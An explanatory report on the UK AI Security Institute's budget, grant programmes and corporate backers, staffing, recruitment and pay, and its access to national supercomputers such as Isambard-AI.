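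Of these years, only 2025-26 has both ended and had a budget in the institute's name. That budget was £69.0 million, but we cannot tell how close spending came to it. DSIT did not list AISI among the main reasons for its underspend, but this does not show that AISI spent its full budget. DSIT did not list ARIA either, and ARIA spent only about £152 million of its final £183.7 million budget.

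## Grants to outside researchers and contributions from partners

AISI pays outside researchers to do some of its work. Since 2024 it has run three grant programmes: the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. DSIT does not publish how much of AISI's budget goes to these programmes. The £27 million advertised for the Alignment Project includes money from companies, charities and other governments.

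| Programme | Total | Grant size | Awards | Who runs it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4 million, planned to reach £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 | AISI with UKRI | No public figure for a second phase |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | No public figure | AISI | Closed to applicants since August 2025 |
| Alignment Project | Over £15 million, later over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 | AISI with partners | Closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 |

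### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The government announced this programme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and opened it to applicants that October. It funds research into the risks of hospitals, banks or transport networks depending on AI. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the government initially committed £4 million and planned to raise this to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed. AISI awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000, which would total £4 million if every project received the maximum.

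AISI administered the grants with UKRI, whose Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK led the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before AISI chose the final 20, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Every project includes a British organisation. For example, the Alan Turing Institute is studying AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, and the Health and Safety Executive's science centre is working on AI in high-hazard industries.

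AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) had a section on getting funding from a second phase, but there is little sign that it took place. AISI's 2025 *Grants* page mentions only the 20 projects, and in August 2025 AISI encouraged unsuccessful first-phase applicants to apply to the Alignment Project instead. The other £4.5 million may have gone to the newer programmes, so £4 million is the safer figure.

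### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, three weeks after AISI took its present name. It offered £5 million for research on AI misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Universities and nonprofit organisations in any country could apply.

AISI ran this fund itself. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. If AISI shortlisted them, one of its researchers helped them write a full proposal, typically over two weeks, and AISI then made a decision within four weeks. AISI pays its grantees monthly in arrears, once they report progress against agreed milestones, so a university has to cover the early costs of a project. In exceptional cases, AISI can make one payment in advance.

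At the advertised sizes, £5 million would pay for between 25 and 100 grants. The government promised to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks, but AISI's *Grants* page doesn't give the number of awards. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, adds little. It gives a closing date of 1 August 2025 and lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contract, which looks like a placeholder. The government announced £5 million, but AISI may have awarded less.

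### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million to support alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* described three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital from private funders.

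The £15 million (about $20 million) was a large sum for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was much larger, at £59 million.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. In February 2026, it announced 60 awards and a new funding total of £27 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If all of the money went to these projects, the average award was £450,000. One grantee is LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is designing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Another group, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is applying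 incentive theory to the control of AI systems.

Official descriptions of the £27 million differ slightly. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the available funding as "over £27 million". Two weeks later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m".

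In February, AISI and ministers promised a second round of *The Alignment Project* for the summer of 2026. By August, AISI had stated on the project's website that the programme was closed and a similar one was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason, but its research budget had fallen in April, so money may have played a part. Partners may also have had nothing more to give, since by then AISI described the whole £27 million as awarded.

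### Who contributes, and in what form

AISI lists 16 backers of the Alignment Project, including itself. Only two have a published amount.

| Backer | Type | Form of support | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Public | Grants | None |
| UKRI and ARIA | Public | Not stated | None |
| Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes | Public | Not stated | None |
| Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Charity with much public funding | Not stated | None |
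| OpenAI | Private company | Cash grant | £5.6 million |
| AWS | Private company | Cloud credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | Private company | Computing resources | None |
| Microsoft | Private company | Not stated | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Private, mainly philanthropic | Not stated | None |
| Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures | Private investors | Probably venture investment | None |

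Under the Alignment Project, universities and nonprofits receive grants, while a company may receive a venture investment in exchange for equity (AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Unlike a grant funder, an investor can hope to get the money back with a profit.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, so at least 21% of the total is private, and the share is probably higher. The total grew by £12 million between July 2025 and February 2026, which AISI credited to its new partners. If they supplied all of that growth, they account for 44% of the total, although one of them, the Australian institute, is public.

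It is unclear whether the AWS credits were part of the £15 million that AISI told applicants it had to distribute. AISI separately mentioned "a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers", which suggests that the credits were additional. If they were included, they made up as much as a third of the £15 million, and AWS and OpenAI together supplied up to 39% of the later £27 million. Credits also tend to cost a cloud company less than the same amount in cash, because it values them at the prices it charges customers.

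AISI, UKRI and ARIA have not published their shares, so the published figures don't show how much of the £27 million fund is British public money. Counting the full amount as British government spending could overstate that spending by £10 million or more.

### The grants' share of the budget

DSIT has not stated whether AISI's grants come out of its annual allocation. AISI's website lists its annual funding and the ability to "mobilize" over £15 million in grants as separate resources, but the two probably overlap. AISI told applicants that DSIT funds its part of the Alignment Project, and DSIT's research tables have no separate line for the grants, so AISI's own contributions most likely come from its allocation. The £15 million probably also includes partners' money, because it matches the Alignment Project's total at launch.

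The partners' money, however, seems to be on top of the allocation. A grantee signs an agreement with "the funder(s)", which need not include AISI, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant. Much of this money may never pass through a government account.

AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The shorter length may be a result of the government's yearly budgets, since AISI planned to notify successful applicants in November 2025 and a four-month project starting then would finish around the end of the financial year. But AISI did not announce the awards until February, so part of the cost may have moved into 2026-27.

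A rough estimate of the grants' share is possible for 2025-26, when AISI's final budget was £69.0 million. It depends mostly on how much of the Alignment Project's original £15 million AISI supplied:

- If AISI supplied none of it, the other two programmes would cost £4 million + £5 million = £9 million, or 13% of the budget.
- If AISI supplied half, the total would be £16.5 million, or 24%.
- If AISI supplied all of it, the total would be £24 million, or 35%.

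The first case is too low for the Alignment Project, because AISI funded some projects directly. All three cases assume that AISI awarded the full amounts and paid them within one year, which probably overstates the cost. UKRI may also have paid for some of the systemic grants. A share of between a tenth and a quarter of the budget seems most plausible, leaving at least three quarters for AISI's own staff, testing and other costs.

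### Company money and independence

OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to the Alignment Project, and AISI tests the safeguards on both companies' models through voluntary collaborations. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes these collaborations. A company that disliked AISI's findings could withdraw its contribution or its cooperation, and AISI might soften its criticism to avoid this.

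*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay about the nonprofit evaluator METR, makes a general version of this objection: "Funding dependency creates a ceiling on criticism." The essay argues that METR's financial independence did not remove the problem, because METR still needs companies to let it test their unreleased models. AISI is in the same position. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it would depend on OpenAI's goodwill even if OpenAI had never given it money.

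OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution is also small beside AISI's own budget, equal to about 8% of its funding for 2025-26. The money goes to outside researchers, so AISI could still pay its testers if OpenAI withdrew. AISI depends on OpenAI more for access than for money. A public falling-out with OpenAI or Microsoft would still be embarrassing, because ministers announced both companies' support at an international summit and called the Alignment Project AISI's flagship.

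The stated safeguards mainly concern how AISI selects projects. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only allows the fund to support more proposals that have already passed review. The timing supports this, because applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its grant. AISI checks for conflicts of interest from the first stage. The AISI researcher who helps an applicant cannot sit on the panel that assesses the full application, and a separate board makes the final decision.

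These rules leave contributors some room for influence. AISI told applicants that certain funders might apply "additional scoring methodologies", and that any restrictions on publishing results would depend partly on the funder. The seven expert advisers who guide the project's research focus include Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Experts in this field often have such ties, but it would be reassuring to know which decisions Kolter and Levine stay out of.

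A bigger gap is that the safeguards do not cover model testing. AISI does not state in its published rules for the Alignment Project whether the staff who test a company's models are separate from those who deal with it as a funder. Even if AISI chooses grants fairly, it might still test a contributor's next model less strictly.

Public backers can have ties to AI companies too. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who had taken a senior role at Anthropic. She called his plan to keep both posts "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards protected ARIA's independence (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her complaint was about ARIA, not AISI, but ARIA and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project.

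Company support for government AI work grew much larger in October 2026, when the government launched an AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertised "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". Only £100 million of this is public money. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also described the companies' share as credits and access rather than cash.

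The lab's funding is separate from AISI's £120 million in the same package, so these contributions do not belong in AISI's accounts. But the Cabinet Office, as AISI's parent department, now has a stake in good relations with both companies that is much larger than anything in the Alignment Project. OpenAI's promise to the lab is worth, at face value, about 18 times its grant for alignment research.

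## How the staff grew, and how they are recruited and paid

In June 2026 AISI had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them researchers and engineers. Three years earlier, DSIT had employed a single AI researcher. The total comes from AISI's advertisement for a new director, *Director AISI*, which describes staff working in research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security. Up to about half of the staff therefore do non-technical work. AISI did not state whether the 200 was a headcount or a full-time equivalent.

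### Staff numbers since 2023

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join the department and advise Donelan. Hogarth told the Lords that the Taskforce had ten expert researchers by mid-September. His progress reports instead gave the researchers' combined years of experience, which rose from three in June to more than 50 in early September, 150 by the end of October and 168 in January 2024.

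Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled, but he probably meant its combined years of experience, which rose from 50 to 150. A tripled headcount would have meant growing from ten researchers to about 30 within seven weeks, yet AISI had only 23 technical researchers the following February. Combined experience is a poor measure of headcount, because one professor with 20 years in the field adds as much to the total as ten recruits with two years each.

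Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, put the team at 23 people and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. By May the team had grown to more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). To reach the target, it needed another 20 to 30 people in about seven months.

It is unclear whether AISI met the target. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, gave no staff number. A year later, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by Ilott's successor, said the team had grown but also gave no number. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what ministers were doing to strengthen AISI's capacity and resources. Baroness Lloyd's answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, was about international partnerships and did not mention staff.

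The next figure for technical staff is in DSIT's annual report for 2025-26, which lists more than 100. If the team grew from about 30 in May 2024 to about 100 in spring 2026, it gained a net three people a month, slightly faster than in early 2024. In September 2023 Hogarth had planned to enlarge the team by "another order of magnitude", and AISI did this in less than three years, starting from ten researchers.

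In November 2026 the AI Security Institute still reported "100+ technical staff" on its website. This figure is only a minimum, so it doesn't show whether the team had grown since the summer.

| Date | Number | Group | Technical or total | Headcount or full-time equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in DSIT | Technical | Headcount | Hogarth |
| September 2023 | 10 | Expert researchers in the Taskforce | Technical | Not stated | Hogarth's evidence to the Lords |
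| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers in AISI | Technical | Not stated | Hogarth |
| February 2024 | About 200 | AISI and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate together | Total for both | Not stated | Parallel Parliament |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers in AISI | Technical | Not stated | AI Security Institute |
| June 2026 | About 200 | All AISI staff | Total | Not stated | AI Security Institute |
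| July 2026 | Over 100 | AISI technical staff | Technical | Not stated | DSIT |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | AISI technical staff | Technical | Not stated | AI Security Institute |

### Why the published figures conflict

The two figures from February 2024 differ almost ninefold because they count different groups. On 5 February Hogarth announced 23 technical researchers. Two weeks later a minister, Saqib Bhatti, was asked how many civil servants worked on the government's register of AI risks. In a written answer republished by Parallel Parliament, he said ten did, in a central team within "the wider AI Policy Directorate and AI Safety Institute". His figure of "roughly 200 officials" therefore covered both organisations, and included officials who worked on regulation, strategy and Britain's own AI capability.

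AISI's research team more than quadrupled, from 23 people in 2024 to more than 100 in 2026. The whole institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, but its overall growth cannot be calculated because the government did not publish AISI's total for 2024. The earlier figure of 200 was not AISI's own total, and the 23 counts only researchers, so neither can be compared with the 2026 total.

Estimates of how well funded AISI is also depend on which staff are counted. Its £60 million research budget for 2026-27 is £300,000 per member of staff, or £600,000 per member of technical staff. A comparison with another organisation has to count the same kind of staff at both.

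Some staff have worked part-time. Yarin Gal kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford when he became the Taskforce's research director in 2023, and Chris Summerfield, a research director since 2024, still leads a laboratory there. If AISI has many part-time staff, a headcount of 200 overstates the working hours available to it.

### Hiring from companies and universities

The Taskforce's first researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three smaller research groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023. The best-known recruit was Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and became a research director in early 2024. Hogarth recalled that a potential recruit had told him the previous summer that he might find some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey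 Irving". AISI has continued to recruit from such companies. Pawan Mudigonda, one of its two research directors in November 2026, came from Google DeepMind.

Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes Hogarth's October 2023 report on why machine-learning researchers were hard to recruit. Their pay had "ballooned", and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. Hogarth could not compete on pay, so he emphasised public service and the chance to have influence.

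Irving's reasons for joining suggest that this appeal could work. In *Why I joined AISI*, he described coordination as important and under-resourced. He had worked in AI for ten years, and this was his first government job. When he left in 2026, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that research there led to policy unusually directly and that staff had a lot of access to senior decision makers. He was also encouraging others to apply, so his account is partly a recruitment pitch, but he had worked at the institute for about two years and no longer depended on it for a full-time job.

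AISI also took on staff temporarily from other organisations. In September 2023 Hogarth announced that the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, would join on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. An agreement with Canada in May 2024 was meant to let staff move temporarily between the two countries' institutes. AISI has not published the number of secondees or who pays their salaries.

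AISI did some of its recruiting through the usual civil service route. In January 2024 WiredGov carried adverts for people to lead AISI's tests of cyber misuse and loss of control, with applications through the Civil Service Jobs website. Each lead was to build and run a team, so it was especially important to fill these posts quickly.

### Appointments without open competition

The law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, can make exceptions. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because many of the people it wanted to hire expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT argued that AISI's work was urgent and needed skills it could not find elsewhere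 in government.

Pay was another obstacle. Departments could initially approve exceptions themselves for up to two years, but only for grades below Pay Band 2, the level of a director (Civil Service Commission, 2024). At that level and above, they needed the Commission's approval in advance. AISI was recruiting engineers on director-level pay, so it would ordinarily have needed that approval for each hire.

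The Commission and AISI instead tried out "class approvals", which let AISI hire several people for a specified type of role without first submitting each name. AISI must follow set conditions, including several technical and behavioural interviews, and report its appointments to the Commission. The Commission started with a small number of posts, later raised DSIT's allowance and has since used the same approach with other organisations.

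The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments that DSIT reported between April and October 2025, all of them temporary and for 24 months. They included the heads of testing and alignment, as well as research and software engineers. The list covers anyone with the grade or salary of Pay Band 2, so the engineers were probably included because of their pay.

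AISI was the only organisation on the list to make temporary appointments. The other 18 entries, from across government, were all secondments. AISI's true number may be higher than 15, because the Commission left out people whose names it had redacted for confidentiality.

AISI also used exceptions for less senior posts. In its *Response* to questions about such appointments since July 2024, DSIT reported three in August 2024: two at Grade 7, a middle-management grade, and one at the grade below. DSIT called this number typical and wrote that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at AISI.

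People could reasonably object that hiring without open competition gives strangers less of a chance and makes it easier for managers to hire people they already know, which is a real danger in a field as small as AI safety. The Commission wrote to departments in August 2024 about the importance of public trust in appointments by exception. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, said the arrangement with AISI had not lowered standards, though she was describing a scheme the Commission had helped design. The interviews and published names are useful safeguards, but they do not show who might have applied to an open advert.

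In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to continue to "empower" the institute to hire the staff it needed, according to Research Professional News.

Other civil service rules still limit whom AISI can hire and how quickly. The director's post was open mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to some Europeans with rights in Britain, which excluded most Americans. The successful candidate also needed security clearance, which can easily take longer than the week AI companies allow for the whole hiring process.

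### The San Francisco office

In May 2024 AISI announced that it would open an office in San Francisco, close to several of the largest AI companies. It wanted to recruit there and to work more closely with the American government's institute. It said vacancies would open "soon".

techUK (2024) reported the next day that AISI had already opened the office, but AISI had announced only "plans" for one. Ilott and Leung did not mention it in their review six months later, and nor did Beaumont at the end of 2025. In November 2026 it was also absent from the list of resources on AISI's website. If the office opened, it probably stayed small. AISI may also have dropped the plan after the change of government in July 2024, but it does not appear to have announced either an opening or a closure.

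Recruiting in San Francisco would be difficult because AI researchers probably cost more to hire there than anywhere else in the world, and AISI was already struggling to compete for them in London.

### Grades, allowances and advertised pay

Civil service pay depends mainly on grade. *Delivery Manager- AI & Future of Work Unit*, the AI Security Institute's advert for a non-technical Grade 7 post in DSIT's AI group, offered £54,415 to £64,995. New recruits normally start at the bottom of the range, which was £58,040 in London. The director's post offered £100,000 to £162,500. Dunton reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that the post of director general, who sat above AISI and oversaw DSIT's whole AI group, offered £174,000.

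The basic salaries at these grades would not attract many experienced AI researchers, so AISI adds a technical allowance. In 2025 it advertised jobs for researchers and engineers at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. The allowance made up about half of this, and AISI paid pension contributions only on the basic salary.

| Post | Grade | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery manager in DSIT's AI group, 2026 | Grade 7 | £54,415 to £64,995 |
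| AISI researchers and engineers, 2025 | Basic grade plus technical allowance | About £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Director of AISI, 2026 | Director | £100,000 to £162,500 |
| Director general for emerging technology and AI, 2026 | Pay Band 3 | £174,000 |

The most senior researchers can therefore earn more than the minimum pay for the institute's director. This is unusual in the civil service, where managers generally earn more than the specialists they manage, but common in technology companies.

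AI companies still pay much more than AISI. For a researcher on £105,000 at AISI, the tenfold gap that Hogarth described in 2023 would mean an offer of more than £1 million a year. That is plausible for a leading researcher who receives company shares, but far too high for an ordinary software engineer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri agreed in November 2026 that AISI paid less than the private sector, but judged that it had brought top technical talent into government.

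The pension makes up a little of the difference. The employer contributes 28.97% of pensionable pay, or £28,970 a year for a director on £100,000, which is far more than most private employers offer. The contribution is a smaller share of total pay for researchers whose allowance does not count towards the pension. It is also unlikely to persuade a 28-year-old to choose the institute over Anthropic or OpenAI, where they could have shares.

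Basic pay rises slowly. The FDA, a trade union for senior public servants, reported an overall civil service pay award of 3.5% for 2026. Senior civil servants received 2.5%, with a further 1% set aside for pay progression and £5,000 added to the minimum of each pay band. AISI cannot change the national pay scales, so it will have to use the technical allowance if it wants to respond to a sudden rise in company pay.

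### Departures and changes at the top

AISI does not publish how many staff leave each year, but changes among its leaders are easier to follow. Two early research leaders had left by February 2024. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, returned to university work after spending six months helping to set up the Taskforce. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October 2023, gave up that role to concentrate on other projects. Rajkumar, the only researcher in June 2023, left the civil service in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported.

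Ilott ran the institute from September 2023 until the autumn of 2025. He was replaced by Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer interpreted the choice as a sign that AISI would concentrate on national security (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Ilott remained close to the institute. By June 2026 he was DSIT's director general for emerging technology and AI, and in August he became head of a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The new taskforce is separate from the 2023 one.

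In June 2026 DSIT advertised AISI's two top jobs at the same time. The director would be responsible for policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer would set the technical direction as an equal co-leader. DSIT expected the new director to stay for at least three years, longer than either Ilott or Beaumont had, but the commitment was not binding.

Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was director by 7 September, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting. The change of director and the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July may have contributed to the delay.

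Leung gave up her full-time role as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving, by then chief scientist, also left his post in 2026 and agreed to continue as an adviser.

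The post of chief research officer may still be vacant. In November AISI's website listed no one in the role, but it listed two research directors and a chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister that month as AISI's two directors. Perhaps AISI decided to have its research directors, Summerfield and Mudigonda, share the research leadership instead of appointing one person above them.

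In May 2024 Hogarth was AISI's chair, Ilott its director, Leung its chief technology officer, and Irving, Summerfield and Gal its research directors. By November 2026 the website listed only Hogarth and Summerfield in the same posts. Irving and Leung stopped being full-time leaders in the same year that AISI got a new director and a new parent department. But AISI kept some of their knowledge through their part-time roles, and Burnikell had been there from the start.

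Fixed terms make further departures likely. The 24-month terms of the 15 people on the Commission's 2025 list will end during 2027, unless AISI extends their appointments or they get permanent jobs. If all 100 technical staff were on 24-month terms and none stayed on, 50 would leave each year, and AISI would have to hire about four people a month to stay the same size. The actual number of leavers is presumably much lower, but AISI has added only about three technical staff a month, net of departures, since May 2024, so replacing leavers could easily take up much of its recruitment effort.

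Some of those who leave will probably join the companies whose models AISI tests. Civil service rules on outside jobs applied to the Taskforce's staff from the beginning, and let the government set conditions on a former official's new work. The rules give some protection against testers favouring a future employer, but they also give researchers another reason to stay at a company rather than join AISI.

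### What the staff probably cost

Neither AISI nor DSIT publishes the institute's pay bill, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming 200 full-time staff, half of them technical, with average pay of £105,000 for technical staff and £60,000 for everyone else. The employer also pays pension contributions of 28.97% of pay and National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of pay above £5,000.

| | Technical staff | Other staff |
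|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 100 |
| Average pay | £105,000 | £60,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | £30,400 | £17,400 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £15,000 | £8,250 |
| Cost per person | £150,400 | £85,650 |
| Total | £15.0 million | £8.6 million |

The average cost is about £118,000 per person:

200 × £118,000 = £23.6 million

That is 39% of the £60 million budget for 2026-27. The estimate depends most on the cost of technical staff. If each cost £200,000, the total would rise to £28.6 million, or 48% of the budget. The estimate also counts pension contributions on all of a researcher's pay. If AISI paid them on only half, the total would fall by about £1.5 million. DSIT's administration budget may also have paid for some non-technical staff, which would reduce the cost to AISI's research budget.

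Mixing up the two staff counts would cause a much larger error. Multiplying the average cost by only the 100 technical staff gives £11.8 million, half the estimate above. Applying the technical rate to all 200 staff gives £30.1 million.

Staff therefore probably take up between a third and a half of AISI's budget. If grants take up between a tenth and a quarter, roughly £21 million to £30 million a year would remain under the central estimate for outside testers, equipment, computing and everything else. AISI could hire more people by spending less on these, but a larger research team would probably need more of them.

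The pay bill will also rise even if AISI adds no posts. If pay increased by 3.5% a year, the same 200 people would cost about £26.2 million in 2029-30, or 44% of the budget if it stayed at £60 million. AISI would have to find the additional £2.6 million by cutting other spending, leaving posts empty or using some of the £120 million that the Chancellor announced in October 2026.

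## Access to national supercomputers and other compute

After paying for staff and grants, AISI probably has £21 million to £30 million a year for everything else, far too little to build a supercomputer. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, puts the cost of Isambard-AI, Britain's fastest, at £225 million. AISI instead shares national machines with many other users. It advertises priority access to £1.5 billion of compute, but that figure is a poor guide to how much computing it gets.

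### What the institute needs compute for

Much of AISI's testing involves agents. A tester gives a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and lets it plan, run software, read the results and try again, sometimes for hours. The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task many times. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in five, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 11% chance of seeing no successes (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107).

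Where the model runs depends on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so AISI normally sends requests over the internet to models running on chips in the companies' data centres. AISI still needs ordinary computers for the simulated network, but few or no AI chips. The company may charge for each request or give AISI free access.

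Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can host one on a national supercomputer or in a rented data centre and run tests that companies would not normally allow on their servers, such as retraining the model to remove its safeguards. AISI reports on its home page that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. As this gap narrows, testing open models early becomes more important, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

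AISI also cannot lose access to a model that it hosts itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that AISI's early access to companies' best models had been under threat. In June the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, according to Olson, though it is unclear whether this affected government testers. More chips would not have protected this access, since AISI can host only models whose weights it has.

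AISI's partners also train models for experiments. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project by Geodesic Research and AISI on whether science fiction can make AI misaligned with human interests. Researchers can study such a question by training several versions of a model on different collections of text and comparing their behaviour.

Even fairly small models take a lot of computing to train. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A hypothetical model with 7 billion weights and 500 billion tokens of text would need 2.1 × 10²² calculations. One AI chip that sustained 400 trillion calculations per second would take about 14,600 hours to do them, so training four versions would take about 58,000 chip-hours.

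### The chip-hours in one test campaign

Suppose AISI wants to test the cyber abilities of a large open-weight model on 100 tasks. It uses four set-ups, testing the model with and without its safeguards and with two sets of software tools, and makes ten attempts at each task in each set-up. An average attempt lasts five hours. One copy of the model runs on 16 chips and can serve 20 agents at once. These figures are illustrative, not AISI's own.

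- 100 tasks × 10 attempts × 4 set-ups = 4,000 attempts
- 4,000 attempts × 5 hours = 20,000 hours of agents' work
- 20,000 hours ÷ 20 agents at once = 1,000 hours for one copy of the model
- 1,000 hours × 16 chips = 16,000 chip-hours

At an assumed rental price of £2 per chip-hour, the campaign's 16,000 chip-hours would cost £32,000, roughly a third of a researcher's annual salary. The campaign would need 76,800 chip-hours if an average attempt lasted a whole day, or 64,000 if one copy could serve only five agents at once.

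The number of chips available at one time also matters. One copy of the model would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to finish the campaign, while ten copies on 160 chips would finish in just over four days using the same number of chip-hours. Priority on a shared machine is therefore most useful to a tester with a deadline. But AISI's tightest deadlines are probably for closed models that it tests shortly before release, and those usually run on the companies' servers.

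The cost of using a closed model depends on tokens instead of chip-hours, so a supercomputer would not reduce it. If each of the 4,000 attempts used 5 million tokens at an average of £2 per million, AISI would owe the company £40,000 unless it had free access.

### Isambard-AI, Dawn and later machines

Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in February 2026 that scientists, public sector organisations and smaller companies in Britain could use the AI Research Resource (AIRR) supercomputers for free, according to an answer republished by Parallel Parliament.

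Its largest machine is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol operates at the National Composites Centre near Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the government's guidance page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each combines an AI chip with a general-purpose processor. If all of them ran constantly, they would supply about 47.7 million chip-hours a year, enough for nearly 3,000 campaigns like the one above.

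When the government announced the first phase of the AIRR in November 2023, it planned to have Isambard-AI working by summer 2024, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. Early users got access to a small part of the system in late 2024, and the full machine launched in July 2025. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* dates its first regular users to August, about a year later than planned. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that the consultants London Economics still found the speed of the work "remarkable" by the standards of government projects. The work could be both fast by those standards and a year late because the original timetable was very ambitious.

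DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives the AIRR's combined speed as 21 AI exaFLOPS, or 21 quintillion calculations per second. Most of this comes from Isambard-AI. The "AI" in the unit refers to less precise calculations, which are good enough for AI and which chips can do much faster. The usual world ranking of supercomputers measures speed on more precise calculations. Isambard-AI was 11th in that ranking in November 2025 and 15th a year later.

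Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is older and much smaller, with 1,024 Intel chips. It fell from 92nd to 117th over the same year. In January 2026 the government promised to increase the Cambridge site's capacity sixfold by that spring, according to DSIT's first-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

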